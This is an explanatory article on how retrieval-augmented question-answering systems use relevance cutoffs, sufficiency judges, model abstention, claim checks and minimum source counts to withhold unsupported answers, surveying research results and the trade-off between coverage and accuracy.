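# Answering only from retrieved sources: abstention and minimum source counts as guards against unsupported AI answers

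## What do these checks do, and why does retrieval alone not prevent unsupported answers?

A question-answering system that uses a language model can fetch documents for each question and answer only from them. It can also decline to answer when the documents do not contain the answer, and withhold an answer that too few sources support. These checks exist because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones.

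A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, and picks up many facts in the process. These facts are stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so researchers call them parametric knowledge. A model that answers from parametric knowledge alone is answering "closed-book". That knowledge stops at the date when training ended, leaves out private documents, and is thin on obscure subjects. If asked for the year of a little-known court case, a model may well give a realistic-looking year that is wrong. A false or unsupported statement given as fact is usually called a hallucination. Studies define the term differently, so their hallucination rates may not be comparable.

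Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard remedy. The system searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model as context, so the model can answer "open-book". *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the paper's RAG system gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time, against 36.6% for the best closed-book model in the comparison, a far larger model.

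RAG makes a supported answer possible, but it doesn't force the model to use the retrieved passages or to stop when they don't help. That requires a gate, which is a check that decides whether to release an answer.

### One question, start to finish

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) illustrates the problem with the question "When was the director of the film *Parasite* born?"

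The work starts before anyone asks. The operator cuts the documents into short passages (Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million, of 100 words each), and an encoder, itself a small language model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects what the passage is about. When the question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector too. The search then scores every passage by how well the two vectors line up. In Lewis and colleagues' version the probability of choosing passage $z$ for question $x$ is

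$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right),$$

where $\mathbf{d}(z)$ and $\mathbf{q}(x)$ are the vectors for the passage and the question. The system ranks the passages, keeps the top $k$ (5 or 10 in their training runs) and ignores the rest.

Suppose the search returns one passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another giving 1969 as his year of birth. The system puts both passages in the prompt, the text the model works from, along with the question. Neither passage is enough by itself, so the model combines the two facts to write "1969", and the system attaches citations to both passages.

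If we replace the second passage with one about an award the film won in 2019, both passages still concern the right film and may score well in the search, but neither gives the birth year. The model might still write "1969" because it learned the fact in training, or it might write some other year. Either way, the answer can cite both passages, and the reader has to open them to find that neither supports it.

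### Where a gate can sit

A *relevance cutoff* is applied after the search. It drops every passage that scores below a set value, and if no passage survives, the system gives no answer. This takes little computation and removes irrelevant passages. But it scores passages by topic, so the award passage, which is on topic, could still pass. Chen and colleagues tested this weakness using the share of the question's words that appear in the passage. That share distinguished an answerable question from an unrelated one in 99.3% of pairs, but in only 57.3% when annotators had written the unanswerable question about the same passage. Guessing would get 50%. Word overlap is a crude measure of relevance, and better scorers exist.

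A *sufficiency check* tests whether all the passages, taken together, contain enough information for a definite answer to the question. It would accept passages that give the director and the birth year, but reject passages that give only the director and the award. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in the Google Research article *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, suggest running such a check before the model writes anything.

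With *abstention by the model*, the model that writes the answer also decides whether to abstain. The operator can tell it to reply "I don't know" when the passages don't provide enough evidence, or train it to do so. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward scheme to train a model to assess the evidence, pick out the supporting parts, and then either answer or abstain.

An *answer check* runs last, on the finished text. It can compare each claim with the passages, score the whole answer and withhold it if the score is below a threshold, or count the sources that support it. Supporting sources can't be counted earlier because the count requires a candidate answer. If the minimum is two, the system withholds a birth year that appears on only one biography page, even if the page is right.

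### Supported and true are different things

Most of these checks compare one text with another and don't verify whether the retrieved passages are correct.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests support by treating a statement *s* as attributable to passages *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". For instance, one example passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. It supports the statement that he was 25 at the time, although the hearer has to do a subtraction. The test deliberately leaves out whether *P* can be trusted, and Rashkin and colleagues want a separate measure for source quality.

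*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between correctness and groundedness for legal research tools, but sets a stricter standard by also requiring the cited source to be the law that applies. An answer that faithfully repeats a case from the wrong jurisdiction fails this standard, although it passes Rashkin and colleagues' test.

An answer can be supported or unsupported, and true or false, which gives four kinds of answer. Two of the examples in the table below come from Magesh and colleagues. One is a made-up example about same-sex marriage, and the other is a real response from Westlaw, a legal research service. The other two examples come from GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a quotation from the web. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes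 the system.

| The answer is | Example | Gates that can stop it, in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | People use all of their brain. The quotation comes from an article debunking the "10 percent" myth. | None should. A gate that stops it has cost a correct answer. |
| Supported but false | Drinking Red Bull gives you wings. The quotation is the company's slogan. | A source count, if few sources repeat the falsehood; a sufficiency check, if another passage contradicts it. |
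| Unsupported but true | The US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, which does not support the claim. | A relevance cutoff, if the passages are off topic; a sufficiency check or the model's own abstention, if they lack the answer; an answer check in any case. |
| Unsupported and false | A paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules says that certain deadlines are jurisdictional. No such paragraph exists. | The same gates as for an unsupported but true answer. |

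A model can retrieve good passages and still misread them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports wrong answers on a non-trivial share of questions whose context contained the answer. A relevance cutoff and a sufficiency check both run before the model answers, so only a check on the finished answer can catch this mistake.

Much of the downside of these checks comes from blocking true answers that the sources don't support. Joren and colleagues report that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, so a gate that blocked every such answer would discard many correct ones. How much this matters depends on the reader. A correct statement attributed to the wrong case is of little use to a lawyer who has to cite authority, but someone settling a casual argument won't mind the wrong source.

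The gates help least with answers that are supported but false. The Red Bull slogan appears on many pages, so it would probably pass a minimum source count. Menick and colleagues ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA, an adversarial set of questions that tests whether answers are literally true. Human raters judged 59.3% of its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. One reason is that a truthful answer may have no source to quote. GopherCite could quote a page debunking the brain myth, but there may be no page saying that Red Bull cannot make wings grow. Telling the model to abstain does not fix this either. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models with that instruction answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% when a fluent passage supported a wrong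 answer.

### Why better search does not make the gates unnecessary

Chen and colleagues point out that semantic search has no equivalent of a web cache miss, which signals that a requested page is not in the cache. The search ranks whatever is in the index and returns the top $k$ results, even when the index does not contain the answer.

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) describes several ways the needed passage can go missing. The collection may not contain it, the search may rank it too low to make the top $k$, or a later step may drop it before it reaches the prompt. These failures look alike to the model because in each case it receives a handful of passages, most of them roughly on the subject.

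Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by the fictional judge Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a real citation, but a different judge had written the opinion and hardly anyone had ever cited it. The search probably ranked the case highly because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short text used the word "judge" nine times.

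That story also required a second failure, because the model could have replied that the passage did not mention Wilgarten. Models often fail to give that kind of reply. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 openly available models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, and the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions whose evidence was insufficient. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the result does not directly apply to the strongest commercial systems. However, Rashtchian and Juan tested models from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families and report that adding context makes models less likely to abstain.

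Models don't always give unsupported answers when retrieval fails. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no context. When given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context, the same model got 0 of 147 right because it abstained every time. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's team without context, but replied "Not enough information" when given off-topic passages. I can only guess why this one model behaved differently, but off-topic text is easy to reject, whereas many of Chen and colleagues' passages name the right people and lack one fact.

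Commercial retrieval products have shown the same weakness. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters advertised RAG as a way to avoid hallucinations in legal research. When Magesh and colleagues tested the companies' tools on just over 200 legal queries in 2024, each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

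### How the checks developed

Counting sources predates today's language models. In 2001 a Microsoft Research team entered a system called AskMSR in the question-answering track of TREC, an annual evaluation of search technology. Brill, Lin and colleagues explain in *Data-Intensive Question Answering* that any one page may be wrong, but combining many uncertain guesses can produce a much more reliable one. AskMSR rewrote "Who killed Abraham Lincoln?" as fragments of likely answers, such as "killed Abraham Lincoln", and sent them to a web search engine. It then scored each short phrase in the results by how many separate page summaries contained it, giving extra weight to summaries that matched a more exact rewrite.

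That year's track also tested whether systems could decline to answer. According to NIST's *Overview*, questions were no longer guaranteed to have an answer in the collection, and systems could return "NIL". AskMSR made no real attempt at this and put "NIL" in fifth place on every list.

Brill, Dumais and Banko, in *An Analysis of the AskMSR Question-Answering System*, observe that "a wrong answer is often worse than no answer", and they let the system decline to answer when its best answer scored low. They also found that accuracy rose with the amount of matching text. They scored each question 1 if the correct answer came first, 1/2 if it came second and so on, then averaged the scores. The average was 0.238 when no exact-phrase search found anything and 0.628 when such searches found 100 to 400 passages. The number of passages may not be the whole cause, since well-documented subjects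 may be easier. The system's scoring formula also doesn't account for whether pages had copied one another. Exploiting redundancy took many searches. Azari, Horvitz and colleagues (2012), in *Web-Based Question Answering*, put the number at about seven per question, and modelled when the system would do better to give up and ask the user to rephrase.

In the first version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test from Stanford, every question had its answer in the accompanying paragraph, so a system could pick the most related phrase without checking that the text supported it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested abstention by adding 53,775 questions that the paragraphs could not answer, each with a tempting wrong answer nearby. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The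 question is what the treaty was called. The best system scored 66.3 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answer, against 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always abstained. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the tempting ones.

When no retrieved document contained the correct answer to a Natural Questions item, Lewis and colleagues' 2020 RAG system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. They listed this as an advantage, because a system that can only copy phrases from documents would have scored zero. For anyone who wants answers to rest on sources, it is also a drawback, because the retrieved documents did not contain those answers.

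Two years later, GopherCite combined evidence with abstention. It sent the question to Google, drafted up to 64 answers, each with a word-for-word quotation, and used a second model, trained on human ratings, to choose the best. If the best answer scored below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know". On a filtered set of Natural Questions, raters found 80% of its answers plausible and supported when it attempted every question, and more than 90% when it attempted 70% of them. The set had only 115 questions, so the first figure has a margin of error of about six points. Each answer rested on a single quotation, and GopherCite did not count sources, the method AskMSR had relied on.

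## How can a system tell whether the retrieved text is enough?

The simplest gate is the relevance cutoff, which keeps only passages whose similarity to the question is high enough.

*Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) discusses a question that would get past this gate: "Who owns the rail lines in Victoria?" The example comes from FaithEval, a test of whether models stick to the text they receive. The passage lists the companies that run trains there, such as Metro Trains Melbourne and Pacific National, but the test's creators deleted the statement that the government owns the lines. Because the passage is still plainly about rail in Victoria, it would probably clear any sensible cutoff even though it doesn't name an owner.

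A higher cutoff can make things worse. In the *Parasite* example, the passage with Bong Joon-ho's year of birth may not mention the film, while the useless passage about the award does. A higher cutoff might therefore drop the passage the answer needs and keep the useless one.

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested whether a model that measures similarity in topic can also detect whether a passage supports a claim. For sentences taken from long answers, the model ranked a correct source passage first 93.4% of the time, even among decoys with many of the same words. But when the same model was used to predict whether passages supported short factual claims, on 4,000 claim-passage pairs labelled by people, its AUROC was only 0.61. AUROC is the probability that a random supported claim scores higher than a random unsupported one, so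 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models trained to detect support scored between 0.81 and 0.89.

Search scores can look better than this if the test uses the wrong labels. Many benchmarks mark certain documents as relevant to each question, and a test can label a context insufficient whenever those documents are missing. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tried this on a set of conversations. With one of their retrievers, the top search score detected "insufficient" contexts with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best language model that read the text. But these labels only record whether the search found the marked document, which is what a search score should predict. When Kochergin and Konovalov relabelled the contexts by content, a small reading model did best, at 0.74.

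The marked-document label was often wrong. For a question about why glucose meters detect only glucose, the search returned a document explaining that the meter's enzyme is specific to D-glucose, but the benchmark listed it as irrelevant. With the strongest of four retrievers, one model classified 72% of the contexts without a marked document as containing the answer. A small model could answer about two thirds of such questions using text from the other three retrievers, but only about 1% without documents, so most of these contexts probably did contain the answer.

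### What counts as enough

Joren and colleagues propose that a question $Q$ with context $C$ has *sufficient context* exactly when some answer $A'$ is plausible for $Q$ given the information in $C$. This definition doesn't depend on marked documents or a reference answer. "Plausible" means that $A'$ is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, even if it is false. A passage that gives the wrong birthplace is therefore sufficient, and a perfect sufficiency check would let it through.

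The retrieved text isn't enough if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question needs specialist knowledge that the text doesn't provide.

When a question takes several hops, the reader may combine up to four facts but may not invent the links between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" isn't enough to tell where Bob was born. The context is sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

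Suppose someone asks an ambiguous question, such as what sport Mia plays, and the context has a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this context as sufficient because it distinguishes the two and has an answer for each. The system still has to give both answers or ask which Mia the user means, but a yes/no sufficiency verdict doesn't indicate that.

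Retrieved text can be insufficient because it is ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it is sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France.

The train example relies on a fact missing from the context, that Marseille is in France. So the definition allows some background knowledge but rules out specialist knowledge, and people will disagree about the boundary between them. The same problem arises in the rail example, where Jain and Garimella's system accepted the passage as sufficient because companies that operate the railway might be taken to own it. That inference is wrong in Victoria but would be right in many other places.

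Retrieved text is sufficient if it supports some definite answer to the question, so a system can check sufficiency before drafting anything. *Entailment* is a stricter test of whether the text establishes one particular answer. Text that entails an answer is always sufficient, but sufficient text may not entail the answer being tested. For example, a benchmark's reference answer may concern one John Smith while the retrieved page describes another. The page has enough for a definite answer, but it doesn't entail the reference answer.

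### How well a model can judge it

Systems usually automate this check by prompting a language model. A typical prompt, from *S2G-RAG* (2026), a system that keeps searching until it has enough text, tells the model to decide from the context alone. The model must answer "false" if the context doesn't clearly support the answer, even if it learned the answer in training. If the context falls short, the model must also list what is missing, which the system can use for its next search. The prompt forbids vague entries like "need more information".

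Joren and colleagues tested several judges on 115 pairs of question and context that they had labelled by hand. They took the questions from four standard benchmarks and deliberately made the set hard, so an insufficient context often names the person or thing in the question. The best judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, given instructions and one worked example. FLAMe, a smaller model trained for rating tasks, read long contexts in chunks and judged the whole context sufficient if any chunk was. Two baselines also received the reference answer: TRUE-NLI, which is an entailment model, and a method that searched the context for the answer's wording.

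The published precision and recall imply that 62 of the contexts were sufficient and 53 were not, which gives the number of errors of each kind.

| Judge | Sees the reference answer | Accuracy | Insufficient contexts passed (of 53) | Sufficient contexts rejected (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| FLAMe | No | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
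| TRUE-NLI (entailment) | Yes | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| String match | Yes | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

The entailment model rarely passed a bad context but rejected more than a quarter of the good ones, as expected from a test for a single answer. String matching does surprisingly well for a crude method, but a live system couldn't use it without a reference answer to look for.

A sample of 115 is enough to show that the best judge beat the entailment model. They made 8 and 20 errors, and even if they never erred on the same question, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. The sample is too small to rank the top three, which are six or seven questions apart. The 95% confidence interval for the best judge's accuracy runs from about 87% to 96%. For a gate, the rate of passing insufficient contexts matters more, and 4 out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of 3% to 18%. The sample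 also doesn't show how the judge would do on an operator's own users' questions, which may be easier, longer or about a different subject.

### Larger and newer tests

Jain and Garimella tested the same kind of judge, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, on thousands of questions from eleven datasets. Its accuracy ranged from 88% on 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles, to 59% on MuSiQue-Full, which mixes answerable multi-hop questions with similar unanswerable ones. Always giving the same verdict would score about 50% on MuSiQue-Full. Accuracy was also low on questions about Reddit posts (59%), Yelp reviews (62%) and BBC articles (64%).

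The labels may account for part of the gap from 93%. In several sets, the insufficient contexts are ordinary ones with a supporting passage removed, and nobody read each one to confirm the label. Jain and Garimella also discarded every question that GPT-4o could answer without context, when there was a reference answer to check against. A judge can mistakenly rate an insufficient context as sufficient by filling in the missing information from memory, and the filter removes many of these cases from the score. It removed 5,114 of the 7,405 questions in HotpotQA, a set of two-hop questions.

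The model's verdicts also changed between runs. One question asked how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. According to the text, the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. The model rated the text sufficient on one run and insufficient on another, on the grounds that the figure covers all the band's earnings that year. The official label is "sufficient", but the objection seems fair.

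Jain and Garimella ask a small model what information is missing instead of asking whether the text is enough. The model answers five times, the system picks the most typical answer, and GPT-4o checks whether the information it names is absent. This raised accuracy from 59% to 72% on MuSiQue-Full and from 64% to 79% on the BBC questions. On FaithEval, accuracy fell from 78% to 58% because the checker accepted reasonable inferences, as it did with the rail lines. Telling the checker to accept only explicit statements raised the FaithEval score to 90%. That score overstates how well the strict setting works, because Jain and Garimella used the part of FaithEval where the context always lacks the answer, so a checker that rejected every context would have scored 100%.

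Even a strong model often misjudges whether the retrieved text is enough. Chen and colleagues built pairs from six datasets, each pair containing a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same example, and measured how often a judge scored the sufficient one higher. A frontier model got 78.4% of pairs right on average, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 54.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

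Chen and colleagues' own method, RINSE, scored 83.7% using only small models. It adds three scores with equal weight: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient when it reads them together. It takes 36.5 milliseconds per question, which is fast enough to run every time. Its lead over the frontier model was not consistent. On IIRC, a dataset where the number of passages reveals much of the answer, the two tied at 77% when Chen and colleagues compared only contexts with equal numbers of passages. Ranking a pair of contexts correctly is also easier than running a gate, which scores one context at a time and needs a cutoff.

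Small judge models tend to accept insufficient text as sufficient. Kochergin and Konovalov gave judges retrieved text from a different conversation, which should almost never contain the answer. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters labelled 7% to 31% of these contexts sufficient, while two with about 14 billion labelled 4% and 0%. But the two larger models agreed only moderately when they could choose between "yes", "partial" and "no", with a kappa of 0.44. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete.) Kappa rose to 0.74 without the cases that either model had called "partial", so partial evidence accounted for much of their disagreement.

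*SkillPager* (2026) reports a lower figure than Joren and colleagues, from a human check of similar size. Its system selects fragments of written instructions for a task, asks a model three times whether the fragments are enough, and takes the majority verdict. This verdict matched human labels in 82% of 96 cases. The task is different, and the three votes had split in half of the cases, which makes the sample harder than usual. Agreement was 85% when the votes were unanimous and 79% when they split.

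On this evidence, a sufficiency judge is useful but far too unreliable to be the only check, and 93% accuracy looks like the top of the range. Models also often answer correctly from insufficient context, so Joren and colleagues combine the judge's verdict with the model's own confidence.

### Checking an answer after the model has drafted it

After drafting an answer, the system can check whether the retrieved passages support it, usually by splitting the draft into claims and comparing each with the passages. For example, the draft "*Parasite*, which won an award in 2019, was directed by Bong Joon-ho, who was born in 1969" contains three claims. If the retrieved passages cover only the award and who directed the film, the first two claims pass and the year of birth fails. The system can then delete that claim, search again or withhold the whole answer.

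How well a system can tell whether the retrieved text is enough depends on the checker it uses. Ding and colleagues compared eight automatic checkers on four sets of AI-written answers, where people had judged whether the cited text supported each sentence. No checker was consistently among the best. One entailment model led on AttributedQA, a set of short claims, with an AUROC of 0.90, but dropped to 0.53 on LFQA, which has long answers and long source passages. BERTScore, which only measures how similar the words are in meaning, scored highest on LFQA, at 0.91. Long answers alone don't explain the entailment model's drop, because it came first on another set with long answers but short cited passages.

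MiniCheck, a model built for this job, was the safest choice of the eight. It scored 0.85 on LFQA and averaged 0.77 over the four sets. All eight did badly on ExpertQA, where the highest score was 0.62.

A prompted large language model was steadier, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the items. Ding and colleagues also had two frontier models from different companies label 160 items. The models' kappa was 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with the human labels, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right. To find out whether a checker works, operators have to label some of their own answers by hand.

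Claim checking is also harder when the support is spread across several passages. If one passage names the director of *Parasite* and another gives his birth year, a checker that compares the claim "The director of *Parasite* was born in 1969" with one passage at a time may find no support for it.

### Supported, refuted or insufficient

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) scores passages one at a time and then judges the whole set. It gives each draft answer one of three verdicts. An answer is *supported* if the passages establish its central content, *refuted* if they contradict a central claim, and *insufficient* in every other case, including when the passages conflict and nothing resolves the conflict. If the passages give the director's year of birth as 1969, the draft "1969" is supported and "1972" is refuted. If they only name the director, both drafts are insufficient.

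The system returns a draft answer only if the retrieved text supports it, and otherwise abstains. A draft that the text refutes needs rewriting, while one that the text is insufficient to support or refute needs another search.

First, a small language model reads each claim alongside each passage and estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The system then summarises all these estimates: the strongest support, the strongest refutation, how many claims have support, how much the passages disagree, and how confident the search was. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) turns the summary into a verdict. Finally the system computes a score

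$$s = P(\text{supported}) - \beta u,$$

where $u$ measures uncertainty and $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts. The answer goes out if the verdict is "supported" and $s$ reaches a threshold.

The simpler alternatives are to take the highest support score from any passage or to average the scores across passages. The highest score is misleading when one passage looks supportive but another needed fact is missing. Averaging can hide one clear contradiction among neutral passages.

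Qiu and colleagues tested this on 4,026 examples made from HotpotQA questions. Some had all the evidence, some lacked a needed fact, some had only related or irrelevant passages, and some had an altered answer that the passages contradicted. They report macro-F1, which averages performance over the three verdicts and has a maximum of 1. SURE-RAG's macro-F1 was 0.895, compared with 0.652 for averaging the scores and 0.595 for taking the highest score. GPT-4o, asked for the verdict directly, reached 0.728.

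These results should be discounted somewhat. SURE-RAG's summary included search scores that came from the way Qiu and colleagues built the dataset, and without them its result fell to 0.837. Removing the measures of disagreement, conflict or claim support one at a time made almost no difference, although these measures are meant to make SURE-RAG judge the passages as a set. A model of the same type that read all the passages at once scored 0.889. SURE-RAG's main advantage over that model is that an operator can see which passage led to which verdict.

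SURE-RAG helped most as a gate when it released few answers. When it released only the 30% of answers it scored highest, 16.4% of them lacked support, compared with 25.9% for averaging. Qiu and colleagues describe this as a 37% cut in risk, but that is relative to averaging, which is also a gate, rather than to having no gate. When half the answers were released, the figures were 36.0% and 37.8%, and at 70% SURE-RAG did slightly worse than averaging. The reported numbers suggest that only about a third of the test answers had full support, so any gate that releases 70% of them must include many that don't.

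The ranking reversed on HaluBench, a collection of longer and more natural answers. GPT-4o scored 0.739 at spotting bad answers, while SURE-RAG, which was not retrained for the new material, scored 0.334. So SURE-RAG works well on short answers like those it was trained on, but operators shouldn't expect the same performance on other kinds.

### When the evidence stops at a category

A yes/no judgment of sufficiency works poorly when a passage narrows down the answer without giving it. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studies passages that name only the broader category an answer belongs to. In its example, the question is "What disease does lovastatin treat?" The answer in the database is a specific inherited form of hyperlipidemia (high levels of fats in the blood), but the retrieved page mentions only hyperlipidemia.

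They wrote 856 multiple-choice questions about which diseases a drug treats or must not be used with. Each offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". The pages came in three kinds: *named* pages gave the exact disease, *family-only* pages gave only the broader disease family, and *silent* pages gave neither. The main analysis keeps the 481 questions where all the wrong diseases were closely related to the right one, so that knowing the family wasn't enough to identify the answer.

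| Model | Abstained: named | Abstained: family-only | Abstained: silent | Correct when answering: named | Correct when answering: family-only | Correct when answering: silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 55.3% | 83.8% | 95.0% | 59.4% | 84.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.5% | 18.1% | 45.0% | 83.7% | 45.5% | 55.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 43.3% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 53.3% | 60.0% |

All three models abstained much less on family-only pages than on silent ones, and about half of the answers they gave were wrong. Part of this difference in abstention came from the questions, since the models were already more willing to guess on the family-only questions before seeing any page. Rayeed and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each question with and without its page. A silent page raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points, and a family-only page raised it by only 14.7. This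 gap came from OLMo and Granite, as Qwen showed almost none after the correction.

A second experiment is more convincing because it keeps the question the same. Rayeed and colleagues took 130 questions with named pages and made two versions of each page, one with the disease replaced by its family and one with every sentence that mentioned the disease deleted. Neither version contains the answer, but the models abstained 17.4 points less often when the family name was there. Wrong answers rose by 5.1 points and correct ones by 12.3, so the family name carries useful information, but not enough for a reliable answer.

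The obvious fixes didn't work well. The models were often confident in their wrong guesses, so a confidence cutoff would let many through. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen was no more accurate on family-only pages than the 7-billion one. Explicitly telling the models to abstain when the page names only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that gave the exact answer. The pattern was the same in a repeat with 900 questions about which species eat, parasitise or pollinate which others. In that test, only 22–28% of answers from family-only pages were correct, compared with the 20% expected from picking one of the five species at random. Rayeed and colleagues tested only small models, not frontier ones.

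For many readers, the best reply to the lovastatin question would be "hyperlipidemia; the source doesn't specify which type". This reply is true, supported by the page, and more informative than a refusal. The page arguably meets Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context, since hyperlipidemia is a plausible answer to "what disease". It falls short only because the test requires a subtype.

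Rayeed and colleagues never count an answer that names only the disease family as a success. In a small follow-up without answer options, the three models named the family in 17.5% to 45.0% of their replies to family-only pages, and none gave the exact disease. Scoring these replies as failures is fair because the prompt told the models to abstain if the passage didn't settle which disease it was. A prompt that invited the broader answer might have done better, but the researchers didn't try one. How useful that answer is also depends on who needs it, since "pneumonia" may satisfy a curious reader but not a doctor choosing an antibiotic.

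Rayeed and colleagues propose looking the family up in an ontology, a structured catalogue of the specific diseases in each category. When the family was right, the resulting list had a median of 14 diseases and contained the answer 98.5% of the time. Finding the right family is harder, because a drug's Wikipedia article typically mentions about five disease categories, including side effects and other uses. When Qwen chose the family from the page, the list contained the answer for only 30.0% of the facts. Picking a single disease from these lists gave a correct one for 26.8% of the facts, and the most successful method was to ignore the drug and pick the disease with the most published research. They suggest that the system should show the user the whole list unless one candidate is clearly ahead.

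## Where should the line between answering and abstaining be drawn?

A sufficiency judge, an answer check or the model's own confidence can give each draft answer a score, but someone must choose the score above which the system answers. Raising this cutoff blocks more wrong answers but also withholds more correct ones. The right cutoff depends on how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones and how much harm a wrong answer does.

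### Coverage and selective accuracy

*Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those answers that are right. If a system answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 540 right, its coverage is 60% and its selective accuracy is 90%. Judging a system takes both numbers, since it could reach 100% selective accuracy by answering only one easy question.

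Both ideas come from the theory of classification with a reject option, which is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may refuse to classify an input. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, split such a system into a classifier $f$, which produces the answer, and a selection function $g$, which gives the probability of releasing it (usually just 0 or 1). Coverage $\Phi$ and selective risk $R$ are then

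$$\Phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\Phi},$$

where $X$ is the question, $Y$ is the correct answer, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Selective accuracy is $1-R$. Qiu and colleagues use the same formulas but count an answer as an error if the passages don't support it, so it's worth checking whether a published figure is about truth or support.

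Moving the cutoff from lenient to strict traces a curve of accuracy against coverage. If the score is useless, the curve is flat, because the system is in effect dropping answers at random. A perfect score would drop every wrong answer before any right one. A model that is right on 75% of questions could then reach 100% accuracy at a coverage of at most 75%.

*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested abstention on a version of Natural Questions with biased evidence. Abstaining on questions that scored low on an ordinary measure of relevance barely helped. When a separate model assessed the evidence instead, accuracy rose from 52.6% at full coverage to 62.0% at 80% coverage and 78.0% at 50%. A score that ranked every wrong answer below every correct one would have reached about 66% and 100%. These figures imply that about 85% of the first fifth of answers withheld were wrong, but only about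 65% of the next 30%, so the second step discarded more correct answers for each point of accuracy gained.

### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, releasing it earns on average

$$p - c(1-p).$$

This is positive exactly when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if $c = 1$, more than 75% if $c = 3$, and more than 90% if $c = 9$. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it should always guess.

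*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for benchmarks, but chooses the threshold first and calculates the penalty from it. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and the model would lose $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its formula gives 3.) Stating a threshold doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to train models on such targets failed to make them behave differently at different targets.

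Abstention can also be given a score other than 0. If it earns $a$ points, the threshold becomes $(a+c)/(1+c)$. With $c = 3$, a helpdesk that passes unanswered questions to a competent colleague might set $a = 0.5$ and answer only above 87.5%. A service whose users leave when it refuses might set $a = -0.5$ and answer only above 62.5%.

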